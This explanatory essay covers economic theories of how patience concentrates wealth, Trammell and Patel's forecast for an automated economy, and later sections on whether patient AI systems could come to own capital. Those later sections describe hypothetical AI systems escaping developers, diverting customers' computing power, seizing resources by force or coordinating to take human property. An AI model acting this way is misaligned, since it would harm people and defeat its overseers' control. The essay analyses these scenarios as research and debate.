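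Ramsey's household never divides, so its wealth is not split among heirs. If the patient family had also doubled every 25 years, its sixteen heirs would have about £1.2 million each, hardly more than the founder had. A family can keep its fortune together by leaving everything to one child, but only that child benefits. Ramsey's household also never dies, and it cares about its heirs' wellbeing as much as its own. In the biological models, a parent may die before it can enjoy its savings, and each child carries only half of its genes. Selection therefore favours spending some of the money sooner than would maximise the dynasty's wealth.

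Natural selection could still favour the patient family if the family eventually used its fortune to raise many more children. Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness* that Hansson and Stuart's argument depends on assuming that people who consume more leave more descendants. The assumption is reasonable for foragers and subsistence farmers but doubtful for modern countries, where rich families often have no more children than poor ones. A fortune there can grow for generations without making its owners' patience more common in the population.

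The distribution of wealth can also change faster than gene frequencies. The patient owner's share of capital went from 50% to 88% in a century, which is only four human generations. So even if natural selection gave people moderate discount rates long ago, the more patient among them could still accumulate most of the capital today. This requires that people still differ in patience. Collins (2013) reports Hansson and Stuart's view that people whose ancestors lived in the same environment should have similar preferences, while a population with mixed origins, such as that of the United States, need not. Children must also resemble their parents in patience closely enough for the differences to last.

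Some owners of capital have no children and no fixed lifespan, so much of the biological case for impatience does not apply to them. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) compared Hansson and Stuart's work with Blume and Easley's research on markets. He predicted that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win out as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. Exact copying, which software allows, removes the halving of genes from the formula but leaves population growth and mortality in it. An asexual population that doubles every year still has a selected discount rate of at least 69%.

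## The view that patient owners will inherit an automated economy

Most of the biological reasons for impatience don't apply to an owner that never dies or divides. In Becker's economy, though, such an owner still depends on workers, because its capital earns less as machines become more plentiful relative to the people who run them. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI and robotics will end this dependence. Without strong redistribution, they expect nearly everything to end up belonging to the people who are richest when that happens, or their heirs, and especially to those who save the most.

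### How scarce labour limits fortunes

The title is a response to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that fortunes tend to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As capital accumulates, its share of income rises only if doubling capital per worker lowers the ratio of the return to the wage by less than half. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, whose results for the United States strongly suggest that capital does not replace labour that easily. If so, when the rich all save more, their share of income falls and workers gain. In the economy used to illustrate Becker's proof, the fall in the return relative to the wage exactly offsets the growth in capital, so owners always receive 30% of output.

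They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that firms are short of labour. And if machines could already multiply without workers, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

Under full automation, machines can make a close substitute for anything people make, so a new robot is useful even without a new worker. Robots therefore stay useful as they multiply, and capital's share of income tends to 1. Trammell and Patel allow that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but wages would be small compared with the income from capital.

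### What changes in Becker's economy

The two households from the earlier example have discount rates of 3% and 6%, a curvature of 1 and a wage of 1.23 each. The patient one owns all 13.2 units of capital. Now suppose machines can do any work, so capital earns 5% after depreciation and the wage stays at 1.23, however many machines there are.

At 5%, the impatient household still has no reason to save, but the patient one now does. The patient household first consumes 1.14 a year, less than the impatient one, and its consumption then grows by 2% a year.

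| | Start | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the patient household | 13.2 | 255 | 2,040 |
| Its consumption | 1.14 | 8.4 | 62 |
| Consumption of the impatient household | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Wages as a share of net income | 79% | 16% | 2% |

In Becker's steady state, the household that owns all the capital consumes only a third more than the one that owns none. In the automated economy, it consumes fifty times as much after two centuries, even though the wage has not fallen.

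The interest rate also no longer falls to the lowest discount rate, so a household with a discount rate of 4% could add to its capital forever instead of losing it. If the return were 20%, even the household with a discount rate of 6% would become steadily richer. Less patient owners are therefore better off under full automation than in Becker's economy, although their share of capital still becomes negligible.

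In Becker's economy, someone who squanders a fortune still earns a wage large enough to start again. Trammell and Patel argue that once wages are negligible, neither the spender nor the heirs could ever recover their relative position. They expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones for a similar reason, since poor countries have grown quickly by equipping workers who were short of machines.

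### Who inherits

Trammell and Patel published the essay in December 2025, and Patel introduced it as a forecast that the descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors would control the galaxies. In the essay, they predict that the people who inherit the economy will be those who start out richest, are most patient or save as if they were, take close to the growth-maximising amount of risk described by the Kelly rule, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on in the same way.

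If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the starting distribution of wealth would not change. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes such a future, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and all fortunes grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel agree that income inequality would then settle at a constant level, but they expect it to be very high, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63. The Gini coefficient is about 0.75 for American wealth and, they estimate, above 0.9 for share ownership.

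A head start can outweigh patience for a long time. Suppose one owner begins with a thousand times as much as another, but has a discount rate three percentage points higher. If both have a curvature of 1 and earn the same return, the patient owner catches up after about 230 years. If large investors earn higher returns, catching up may take far longer. At a curvature of 1, each extra percentage point of return offsets one percentage point on the discount rate, so the larger owner keeps its lead if its size earns it three more points a year.

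Trammell and Patel think large investors will probably keep an advantage of this kind, because the fastest-growing young firms often sell shares only to them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell has since put less weight on this. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he guessed that small investors would find it easier to buy a share of the whole economy, partly because AI could reduce the cost of the disclosures that public companies must make.

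### Differences in patience and differences in saving

Automation might raise the interest rate far above 5%. Whether this would speed up selection for patience depends on how owners differ. In the first two rows of the table below, two owners have different discount rates and a curvature of 1. In the other two rows, each owner saves a fixed share of their income whatever the return. In all four rows, both owners start with equal wealth and live only on their capital, and growth compounds continuously.

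| How the owners differ | Interest rate | Income saved | Yearly growth | Relative wealth after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rates of 1% and 4% | 5% | 80% and 20% | 4% and 1% | 20 to 1 |
| Discount rates of 1% and 4% | 20% | 95% and 80% | 19% and 16% | 20 to 1 |
| Fixed saving rates | 5% | 90% and 80% | 4.5% and 4% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Fixed saving rates | 20% | 90% and 80% | 18% and 16% | 7.4 to 1 |

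When owners differ in discount rates, the return does not affect the gap between their growth rates. At a 20% return, the less patient owner saves 80% of its income instead of 20%, but falls behind at the same speed. When owners instead save fixed shares of their income, the gap is the difference between those shares multiplied by the return, so quadrupling the return quadruples the gap.

Trammell and Patel rely on the second kind of difference. Their argument requires only that some people "persistently save more than others for whatever reason", and they explicitly decline to explain why the rich save more. This makes the argument more general, but it also means that the people who end up owning most of the capital need not be the most patient. For example, two owners with a discount rate of zero and curvatures of 1.11 and 1.25 are equally patient, but they would save about 90% and 80%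 of their income at any return, so the first would eventually own most of the capital.

When returns are high, a less patient owner's fortune can grow faster than a more patient owner's. Suppose one owner has a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 2, and another has a discount rate of 4% and a curvature of 1. At a 5% return, the more patient owner's fortune grows by 2% a year and the other's by 1%. At a 20% return, they grow by 9.5% and 16%. The less patient owner's fortune grows faster whenever the return is above 7%. So if automation brings very high returns, it would favour owners who always have a use for more wealth over owners who only care more about the distant future.

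Trammell comes close to this view in the interview with Patel. He compares people who run out of uses for their capital with someone who wants to explore the universe and always has a use for more. The would-be explorer saves more and ends up with most of the wealth.

### Whether the return would stay high

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that automation could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 1. He explains that labour's share could vanish only if machines and people became perfectly interchangeable, leaving no task at which people had even a comparative advantage, or if capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine stays above the return owners require, however many machines already exist. Any lasting shortage of land or energy would break that condition.

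Rapid progress also makes it harder for accumulation to continue without limit. A computer chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better, and Albrecht thinks that cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also require a 3% return for waiting, a machine must add 33% of its price to output every year, forever. Otherwise accumulation stops at a large but finite amount, with capital receiving perhaps 70% or 80% of income.

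This weakens the forecast about labour more than the forecast about patience. If accumulation stops, Becker's proof applies again, in an economy where capital matters more. In the two-household example, raising capital's share of output from 30% to 75% would raise the share of consumption funded by returns on capital from 14% to 53%. Trammell and Patel themselves expect natural resources to become the limit eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though probably not for a long time.

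Returns may fall well before that. In one simulated economy in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms automate and output, consumption and the capital stock all rise, but the return on investment falls because capital has become more plentiful. Firms in that economy choose how far to automate, so the result applies more to the transition than to full automation.

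Rapid growth in the number of machines would not guarantee a high interest rate either, as Trammell explained to Patel. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year while the price of a robot, measured in the things people consume, falls by 45%. An owner who reinvests everything has twice as many robots after a year, but can exchange them for only 10% more consumption. The Ramsey rule uses this 10% return. The essay's forecast of interest rates many times higher than 5% therefore depends on how the price of robots changes as well as on how fast robots can build robots.

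Owners must also be able to finance the transition. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when saving out of income from machines can pay for further automation without workers' savings. They call this point "automation breakaway". Suppose that machines earn 60% of output, that their owners save half of it, and that continued automation requires investing 35% of output. The owners can provide only 30%, so workers must provide the other 5%. If automation cuts wages too quickly, workers may save too little to cover that share.

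After breakaway, automation can keep financing itself even if the latest step lowers output, as long as it shifts enough income to owners, who save more of it than workers do. Wages need not disappear in Edhan and Hellman's model, because near full automation people may fill fewer and fewer jobs while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. The model fixes saving rates by source of income, so all owners of machines save the same share of their machine income, and it cannot show which of them would end up with most of the capital.

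### What the winners would buy

People might prefer some services from other people even if machines could make a substitute for everything. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that such services could keep labour's share high. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for an art print they knew a person had made, provided it was the only copy. He argues that if the rich tire of machine-made goods, they will spend more on human company and the return on capital will fall. He adds that past industrialists gave away wealth, for example by building libraries, and eventually died.

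Trammell answers that most people's tastes may not matter much. Suppose that ordinary households spend half their income on services performed by people, and a few accumulators spend 1%. If the accumulators receive 95% of all income, these services take only about 3.5% of spending. In the long run, labour's share depends on the tastes of whoever saved the most. He also thinks that people with an unlimited appetite for wealth have always existed, but have not taken over because they died and left their money to heirs who squandered it or to foundations that spent it.

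Imas concedes that a few exceptional people could be enough if wealth became that concentrated, but he doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He has the stronger argument about most people, but selection needs only a few exceptions, provided that they or their successors last long enough for the difference in growth to matter.

### Taxes, spending rules and birthrates

As their main remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive and global tax on capital. They accept that it would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from saving. The tax would have to be global because investors could quickly shift their holdings toward countries with lower taxes. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other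 after about eight years at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned in equal payments, would not discourage saving. But Trammell and Patel added in January 2026 that it would not stop capital from concentrating if large investors earn higher returns. Preventing that would require taxes that take a larger share of wealth as wealth rises, much like the rising marginal rates that let several owners keep capital in Sarte's model.

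Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers while labour still matters, because owners would save less until their after-tax return recovered. The two-household example supports him. With a 50% tax on capital income, the interest rate must rise from 3% to 6% before the patient household stops running down its capital. The capital stock shrinks by more than a third, and the wage falls from 1.23 to 1.08. Dividing the revenue equally would give each household 0.13, less than the 0.16 it lost in wages. Under full automation, workers would have little in wages left to lose, so the tax would serve them better at the end of the transition than during it.

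Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, a remedy that works only if owners die. They cite evidence that about half of what people leave is money they did not live to spend, so the tax should discourage saving less than it would if people had meant to leave all of it.

They also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the 5% of assets that American foundations must generally spend each year. They think the existing rule would be nearly meaningless once returns are many times higher. It would hardly slow a fortune's growth, but it would still affect shares of wealth, because a foundation that spends 5% of its assets a year grows three percentage points slower than an owner that spends 2%, whether the return is 5% or 50%. If a minimum applied to everyone, the wealth of all owners with discount rates below it would grow at the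 same speed, so patience beyond that point would bring no advantage. But spending is hard to define, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Dos Capital* that requiring people to spend at that scale would lead to enormous waste.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) compares taxes in a simulation of an automating economy. A wealth tax reduces the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income barely changes it. Fortunes in the model diverge because some households persistently earn higher returns, typically by several percentage points, not because they are more patient. The result supports taxing wealth, but it comes from one model, and a country whose AI belongs to foreigners could not tax those owners through a wealth tax on its own residents.

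The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) suggest in *The future of tax policy* that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate. In their working paper, they treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The outcome would then depend on the public's patience as well as the owners'.

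If governments kept incomes close together permanently, Trammell and Patel think the families with the most children could eventually receive most of the income. At present, a larger family means a smaller inheritance for each child and less spent on each child's education. With a guaranteed income near the average, neither would matter much. If everyone had the same income, the impatient family in the earlier example, with sixteen members after a century, would receive sixteen times as much as the patient family of one. Selection would then favor high birthrates instead of saving.

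### Whether property would last

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts that the conclusion follows from its premises and calls the step "basic math". He objects to the essay's unstated premises, above all that people keep owning most of the capital and that everyone respects property claims of unlimited size forever. He points out that property rights have rarely survived upheavals of this kind. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law among superintelligent machines to waving a card that reads "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be the main problem in such a world, since someone who lives comfortably and never ages loses little when another person owns a galaxy.

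Selection for patience needs secure property for much longer than most forecasts about AI do. If there is a 1% chance each year of a revolution or confiscation that wipes out all existing claims, the chance that property survives for 230 years is only about 10%. That is how long a more patient owner needs to catch up with one who starts a thousand times richer. A risk that falls equally on all owners does not change their relative wealth, but it can wipe out their claims before patience has had much effect.

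Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if capital-driven growth arrives, not predicting when it will. They defend the idea that ordinary people could keep political power without economic power. Workers have influence because production needs them, but people can also have influence because they can cause destruction, and AI may spread that ability widely. This could preserve democracy, but it fits badly with the essay's forecast, since a democracy whose citizens have that much leverage seems likely to redistribute the owners' fortunes.

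In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the threat would weaken as states came to run on machines, because engineered diseases endanger people but not data centres. He also expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero even if property rights hold, because AI systems will know better than people which new kinds of capital to own.

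## Whether the most patient AI systems would come to dominate

If Kulveit is right, AI systems will end up with the capital that Trammell and Patel expect patient people to inherit. AI systems might also differ in their discount rates, and compound growth would then favour the more patient ones, as it does among families.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that natural selection ultimately favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children, or use their political influence to shape lasting institutions instead of winning short-term disputes. He expected those who already care about the world a thousand years from now to have the most influence over it. He saw two obstacles that have kept this from happening so far. Animals, including people, mostly follow drives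 and habits and seldom work backwards from a distant goal. Parents also pass on their values badly, as do foundations, because new staff bring values from outside. Machines that could plan well and choose the values of their successors would remove both obstacles.

### Why software might fit the theory better than families

The households in Becker's theorem live forever and never change, and AI systems could come closer to this than families do. A program does not age, although its owner may switch it off or its hardware may fail. Keeping copies in separate places reduces that risk. If each of three copies has an independent 5% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in 8,000, and any survivor can replace the others. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, heirs spend fortunes because they did not inherit the patience that built them, whereas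 an exact copy of a program has the same discount rate as the original. Trammell and Patel add that AI systems may be much easier to commit to a policy than people, who rely on devices such as family trusts to stop their heirs from spending too fast. A system could also use its profits to run more copies of itself, which could earn further profits.

Suppose two systems start with equal holdings and earn 50% a year. One reinvests 99% of its income and the other 90%, so their holdings grow by 49.5% and 45% a year. With a curvature of 1, as in the earlier examples, these reinvestment rates correspond to discount rates of about 0.5% and 5%. The more patient system has 58% of their joint holdings after ten years and 82% after fifty.

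Neither system could grow at these rates for fifty years. By then, the slower one would have turned £1 million into about £117 trillion, more than the whole world now produces in a year. Fast growth therefore leaves little time for selection before the economy reaches some physical limit. After 37 years, the slower system would have grown a million-fold, and the faster one would be only about three times its size. Once the limit lowers the return on capital, selection for patience would continue at the slower pace of Becker's economy.

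Patience might matter most for very distant projects. According to a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018), a mission to settle another solar system could earn a very high return even at current interest rates, if its probes could copy themselves and send back valuable information or goods. For patient, long-lived decision-makers with secure property, the returns could be overwhelming. A venture that takes a century must pay back about 130 times its cost to match an investment that earns 5% a year, but only 2.7 times to match one that earns 1%. As long as machines on Earth earned 50% a year, hardly any voyage would be worth the wait, so patient owners would invest in space mainly after returns on Earth had fallen.

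Robin Hanson also expects long-term planning to prevail eventually. In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes history as a fierce competition to control the distant future that has nevertheless produced mostly short-term behaviour. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and organisations now plan a few years ahead. Hanson sees the same tendency in machine learning systems, which mostly react to their current situation even when training selects them for the final result of a game.

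Hanson mostly describes a lack of skill at planning, which a low discount rate would not fix. Caring about the fiftieth year does not help an owner whose fifty-year plans keep failing. Hanson also thinks that long life is not enough, since even immortals can prioritise the short run. He suggests that people might have to create organisations with longer views by freeing them from tight human control and letting competition reward the ones that plan best. He would welcome the result, because he thinks the world now neglects its future, but he admits that he is uneasy about creating powerful entities with preferences unlike ours.

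### Patience and acquisitiveness

A patient system may stop accumulating capital once it has enough for its goals. Suppose a system's only goal is to run a seed bank that costs £10 million a year. At a 50% annual return, it needs £20 million of capital. If it starts with £1 million and reinvests all its income before opening the bank, it reaches that amount in a little over seven years. It can then stop saving, as Ramsey's thrifty families do when they reach bliss. An acquisitive rival that starts with the same amount and reinvests 90% of its income overtakes it about eight months later.

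The system might also keep a reserve against bad luck. A more patient system would want a larger reserve, because it cares more about the distant years in which something could go wrong. Christiano argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to gather resources, whatever their values. That reason weakens as the reserve grows if the goal takes limited resources, but not if the goal is something like making as many paper clips as possible.

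An acquisitive system with a high discount rate saves little, but it may take what it wants by force. Suppose that a system could seize something worth ten units of whatever it values, but would then lose one unit a year forever to retaliation. At a discount rate of 5%, it values the future losses at 20 units and does not attack, but at 15% it values them at less than seven and attacks. If the attack succeeds, the impatient system may be richer than the patient one for a long time. A system can be confident of compounding its holdings indefinitely only if it is patient, always has a use for more and controls what it earns.

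In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked which values would win such a contest. He began with the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use what they win. For example, a system that wants happy people and one that wants paper clips would gather resources in the same way.

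Carlsmith doubts that the assumption holds against what he calls "locust-like" value systems, whose goal is to grow and consume resources. Thrift alone would give a locust only a small advantage over a very patient system. If one reinvests all of a 50% annual return and the other reinvests 99% of it, the locust takes more than 200 years to become twice as large as the other. The greater danger is that a locust is willing to waste resources to grow faster. In Carlsmith's example, a locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for a system that has a use for the galaxy. Two systems that wanted to use galaxies could agree not to race, but a locust would refuse because it values burning resources.

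Carlsmith's talk is about goals, not discount rates, but it shows a limit to the argument for patience. The patient owner in Ramsey's theory saves in order to consume later, while a locust always prefers to use its capital to grow. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* similarly predicts that after enough further selection our descendants, biological or artificial, will simply and consciously value having more descendants. If so, a low discount rate would be an advantage only at an intermediate stage, and the long-run winners would be systems that value their own multiplication for its own sake.

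That conclusion depends on a mutation or a designer producing such values. Carlsmith concedes that he picked the locust from all possible values because it is such a difficult opponent, and that real competition may never produce one. He would still prevent locusts from arising or growing powerful, but he recognises that the control this requires could become oppressive.

### When copies multiply quickly

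If a population of copies doubles every year, natural selection favours a discount rate of at least 69%. This need not conflict with the case for patience, because the rate applies to copies rather than to wellbeing, and Ramsey drew a similar distinction between discounting money and discounting wellbeing.

Suppose that every copy of a system can make one more copy each year, and that the system can have either one extra copy now or three extra copies in two years. A copy taken now will have become four by then, so a system with a 1% discount rate that aimed to have as many copies as possible in the distant future would take it, as would an impatient system. A system that applied the 1% rate directly to numbers of copies, ignoring how the first copy would multiply, would value three copies in two years at almost three now. It would wait and fall behind. Under rapid growth, a low discount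 rate is therefore a disadvantage only if the system ignores what its alternatives can earn.

When growth is rapid, a system that pauses falls far behind, whatever its reason for pausing. If a system and its rivals double in number every month, and the system stops for a month to check its copies for errors, it will have half as many copies as it would have had, and it will never catch up while everyone grows at the same rate. If it stops for one month every year, after ten years it will have about a thousandth of the copies it would otherwise have had.

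Short delays can matter more than thrift, even at a 50% yearly return. The system that reinvests 99% of its income grows by 44.6% a year if it pauses its growth for one month each year, slightly less than the 45% of the rival that reinvests 90% and never pauses. Carlsmith lists less reflective and less cautious agents among those that might have a competitive advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk worried that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage anyone who wanted more time to think.

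Patient systems have a particular reason to be careful, because they care about the long future they would lose by making a mistake. If careless systems each had a 2% chance per year of destroying themselves, half would be gone within about 34 years. Caution is worthwhile only if it prevents a greater loss than the growth it gives up. In the example above, the monthly pause reduces yearly growth from 49.5% to 44.6%, a loss of about 3% of the system's size each year. On average, the pause would not be worth making to avoid a 2% yearly risk of destruction, but it would be to avoid a 5% risk.

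### Who decides which systems multiply

All of this assumes that the systems decide for themselves when to copy and how much to reinvest. Today, developers decide which systems to train and keep running, and the number of copies depends largely on what customers will pay for. A system that diverted some of its customers' computing power to a project due in fifty years would be a worse product, and its developer would have reason to retrain or withdraw it. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that if a strong government controlled who could reproduce, selection would favour winning its approval. Developers and customers who control copying would shape AI systems in the same way.

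Customers might still pay for some kinds of patience. In the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the blogger Beren claims that companies have relatively little economic incentive to build systems that pursue long-term goals independently, because obedient systems are more useful and easier to control. A commenter replied that an employee who can work steadily towards long-term goals is worth more than one who can't, and is also more likely to stay on task. Both may be right, since customers could want a system that plans decades ahead on their behalf without wanting it to have plans of its own.

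Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it, so an AI system can do all the work while a person's values determine what the work is for. If a university endowment has an AI system invest its money and tells it to reinvest nearly everything, the endowment's patience determines how the fortune grows. The system's own discount rate, if it has one, makes no difference as long as it follows instructions. Selection for patience would then continue among the owners, as Trammell and Patel expect, but we could infer little from it about which AI systems would spread.

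Owners can also reverse the outcome of competition between systems. Suppose one system reinvests 99% of a 50% return and another reinvests 90%. If the first system's owner withdraws a tenth of its holdings at the end of each year and nobody withdraws anything from the second, the second grows faster.

| Years | Thriftier system's share if it keeps its holdings | Its share if its owner takes a tenth each year |
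|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% |
| 50 | 82% | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | less than 0.1% |

After its owner's withdrawals, the thriftier system still grows by about 35% a year, but its rival grows by 45%. Any yearly withdrawal above about 3% of the thriftier system's holdings is enough to make it grow more slowly than its rival. A shareholder who collects a large dividend can have this effect without being hostile to the system. If both owners took the same fraction, the thriftier system would keep its advantage, so the outcome would depend on differences between the owners as well as between the systems.

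A head start or theft can also outweigh thrift. If the less thrifty system starts a year earlier with the same capital, its rival needs about 12 years to catch up. If it steals half of its rival's holdings when the two are equal, the rival needs about 36 years to catch up, and the thief could steal again in that time.

How much thrift matters therefore depends on how easily owners can defend what they have. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. Carlsmith is sceptical of how confidently people make such claims, and he doesn't think competitors can be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a saver might outgrow a well-defended system that saves little, that system might hold off a raider, and the raider could easily rob the saver. Patience would then be an advantage against some rivals and a weakness against others.

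### Whether AI systems would own the capital

Selection among AI systems can determine who owns capital only if the systems can own capital themselves. Beren thinks they will, even if people start out owning all of it and the transition is peaceful. He compares people to the landed aristocracy, who owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance within a century or two. The highest returns came from factories and railways, which newcomers often built from small loans. Landowners could not easily buy a share of every promising firm, and they knew less about factories than the industrialists, so they could not charge enough rent to capture all the gains.

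One commenter on the essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answered that people notice the royal families who survived and forget those who did not. The comparison with aristocrats is about relative wealth, though. Beren thinks many aristocrats' descendants live better than their ancestors did, and he expects people's living standards to rise while their share of the economy shrinks.

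Beren's main argument is that value leaks from established owners to newcomers. Unless people capture everything that independent AI systems produce, the systems will keep a little, reinvest it and earn a return on it. He uses a leak of 1% as an illustration but thinks that established owners probably capture less than half of new value. The table assumes that AI systems reinvest everything and that none of it leaks back to people.

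| Yearly growth of the economy | Share of people's new wealth that leaks to AI systems | Time for people's share of capital to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | about 1,460 years |
| 50% | 1% | about 210 years |
| 5% | 50% | about 29 years |
| 50% | 50% | about 4 years |

If some of the return on people's capital goes to AI systems, people's wealth grows more slowly, just as it would if they were less patient. A fortune whose owner reinvests everything but loses 1% of the return grows no faster than one whose owner reinvests 99% and loses nothing. People could therefore be as patient as Ramsey's thriftiest family and still see their share of the capital shrink. Among the AI systems that received the lost returns, those that were patient and acquisitive would keep more of them, and their wealth would grow faster than that of the rest.

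Trammell and Patel reach the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. They agree that founders and early employees capture much of the value of new firms today, and that this stops old fortunes from growing without limit. But they expect this turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which people own as capital and leave to their heirs. In their account, an AI system cannot accumulate wealth of its own because whatever it earns belongs to its owner. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI systems can own property or are only owned by others.

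A commenter on Beren's essay objected that the existing system doesn't recognise AI property rights. Another thought people would probably keep most of the capital if they learned to align AI systems reliably with their owners' wishes without making the systems less competitive. Owners would then have AI advisers as well informed as any rival and fully committed to enriching them, whereas the aristocracy had to deal with industrialists who worked for themselves.

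The legal bar might not last. According to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI systems whose goals differ from ours might try to escape their developers or persuade people to let them own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would find it very hard to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them, because they would earn the best returns. He also finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to accumulate capital but don't consider that AI systems might. A trust that spends slowly and follows an AI system's advice would behave much like a patient AI owner, even if the system owned nothing.

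Some people think property rights for AI systems would protect human owners. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi contrasts his proposal with one by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, which assumes that AI systems would still want to employ people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi thinks people could live on the returns from their capital without working, because AI systems that owned property would not want to disrupt capital markets by taking people's property. This argument is stronger for patient systems, which would give more weight to the lasting damage.

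Others doubt such capable systems would observe human property law at all. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to assume they would remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, many AI systems might respect one another's property, as countries uphold international law because it is often better for them than war, but have no interest in upholding ours. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might coordinate to take human property while respecting their own, and he says groups that lost power but kept a large share of the wealth have often had their property taken this way.

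Capital markets can survive the seizure of human property if the remaining owners are confident that they are safe, so Assadi's safeguard works only if AI owners fear that whoever took it might take theirs next. Selection for patience would weaken that fear over time, because a system that came to own most of the capital would have few rivals strong enough to threaten it and little need for markets to trade with them in.

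## How strongly and how quickly patience shows up in wealth

Selection for patience can shape who is rich only if its effect is strong enough to show beside those of luck, wages and inheritance, and fast enough to build up before fortunes break up. Economists disagree about both. Becker's proof doesn't settle either question, because in it the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, however small the difference in patience. In practice, the strength and speed of selection depend on how much people differ in patience and how much other factors change their wealth.

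### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment reported in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020). The researchers invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven, and 3,620 completed the experiment. In each saving task, participants had ten blocks of points, worth about $4 each. They could take a block on an earlier date or move it to a later one, when it would be worth more. Waiting eight weeks earned between 5% and 25%, depending on the task. At the end, a wheel spin selected one choice for real payment, so careless answers could cost money.

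The patience score was the average share of blocks that a participant moved from week 8 to week 16. Neither date was immediate, so the temptation of cash today did not affect the score. Epper and colleagues matched the scores to official records of each person's wealth from 2001 to 2015. Banks and other institutions supply those figures, so the study did not depend on what people said they owned.

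Throughout the fifteen years, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third of the same age. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same size, and the gap between the thirds with the richest and poorest parents was 15 percentiles. Going from the lowest patience score to the highest was associated with about 215,000 kroner ($33,000) more wealth, a little under half of the median participant's wealth.

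Patience on its own nevertheless accounts for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, so it is a poor guide to any one person's wealth. We should expect a low figure even if selection works as the theory describes. The study measured patience imperfectly, from a few clicks, and its participants were about 37 on average, so most had been saving for less than twenty years. If two savers with a curvature of 1 start with equal capital, live on it, and differ by one percentage point in their discount rates, their fortunes will differ by only about 22% after twenty years.

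Patient people might be richer because they study for longer, earn more or have richer parents. Without controls, people with the highest patience score ranked 11.4 percentiles higher in wealth than people with the lowest. Controlling for education reduced this gap to 9.6. Adding 59 more controls, including income, school grades, wealth at 18, parents' wealth and attitude to risk, reduced it to 8.5. Epper and colleagues attribute the remaining three quarters of the gap largely to saving. Among people whose ready savings would cover less than a month's income, patience made no measurable difference. A no-borrowing constraint like Becker's would have this effect.

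Wealth might also make people patient, as Irving Fisher thought. To test this, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 Danes aged about 18 to 21 to choose between three jobs. One paid an average salary from the start, another paid little for two years and then a high salary, and the last paid very little for four years and then a very high salary. About thirty years later, those who had chosen the longest wait ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the average salary. After controls for education, income, wealth in 1983 and family situation, the gap was about 3 percentiles. Their later wealth could not have caused their answers, but a rich childhood could have caused both, and the records rarely identify the parents of people born that early.

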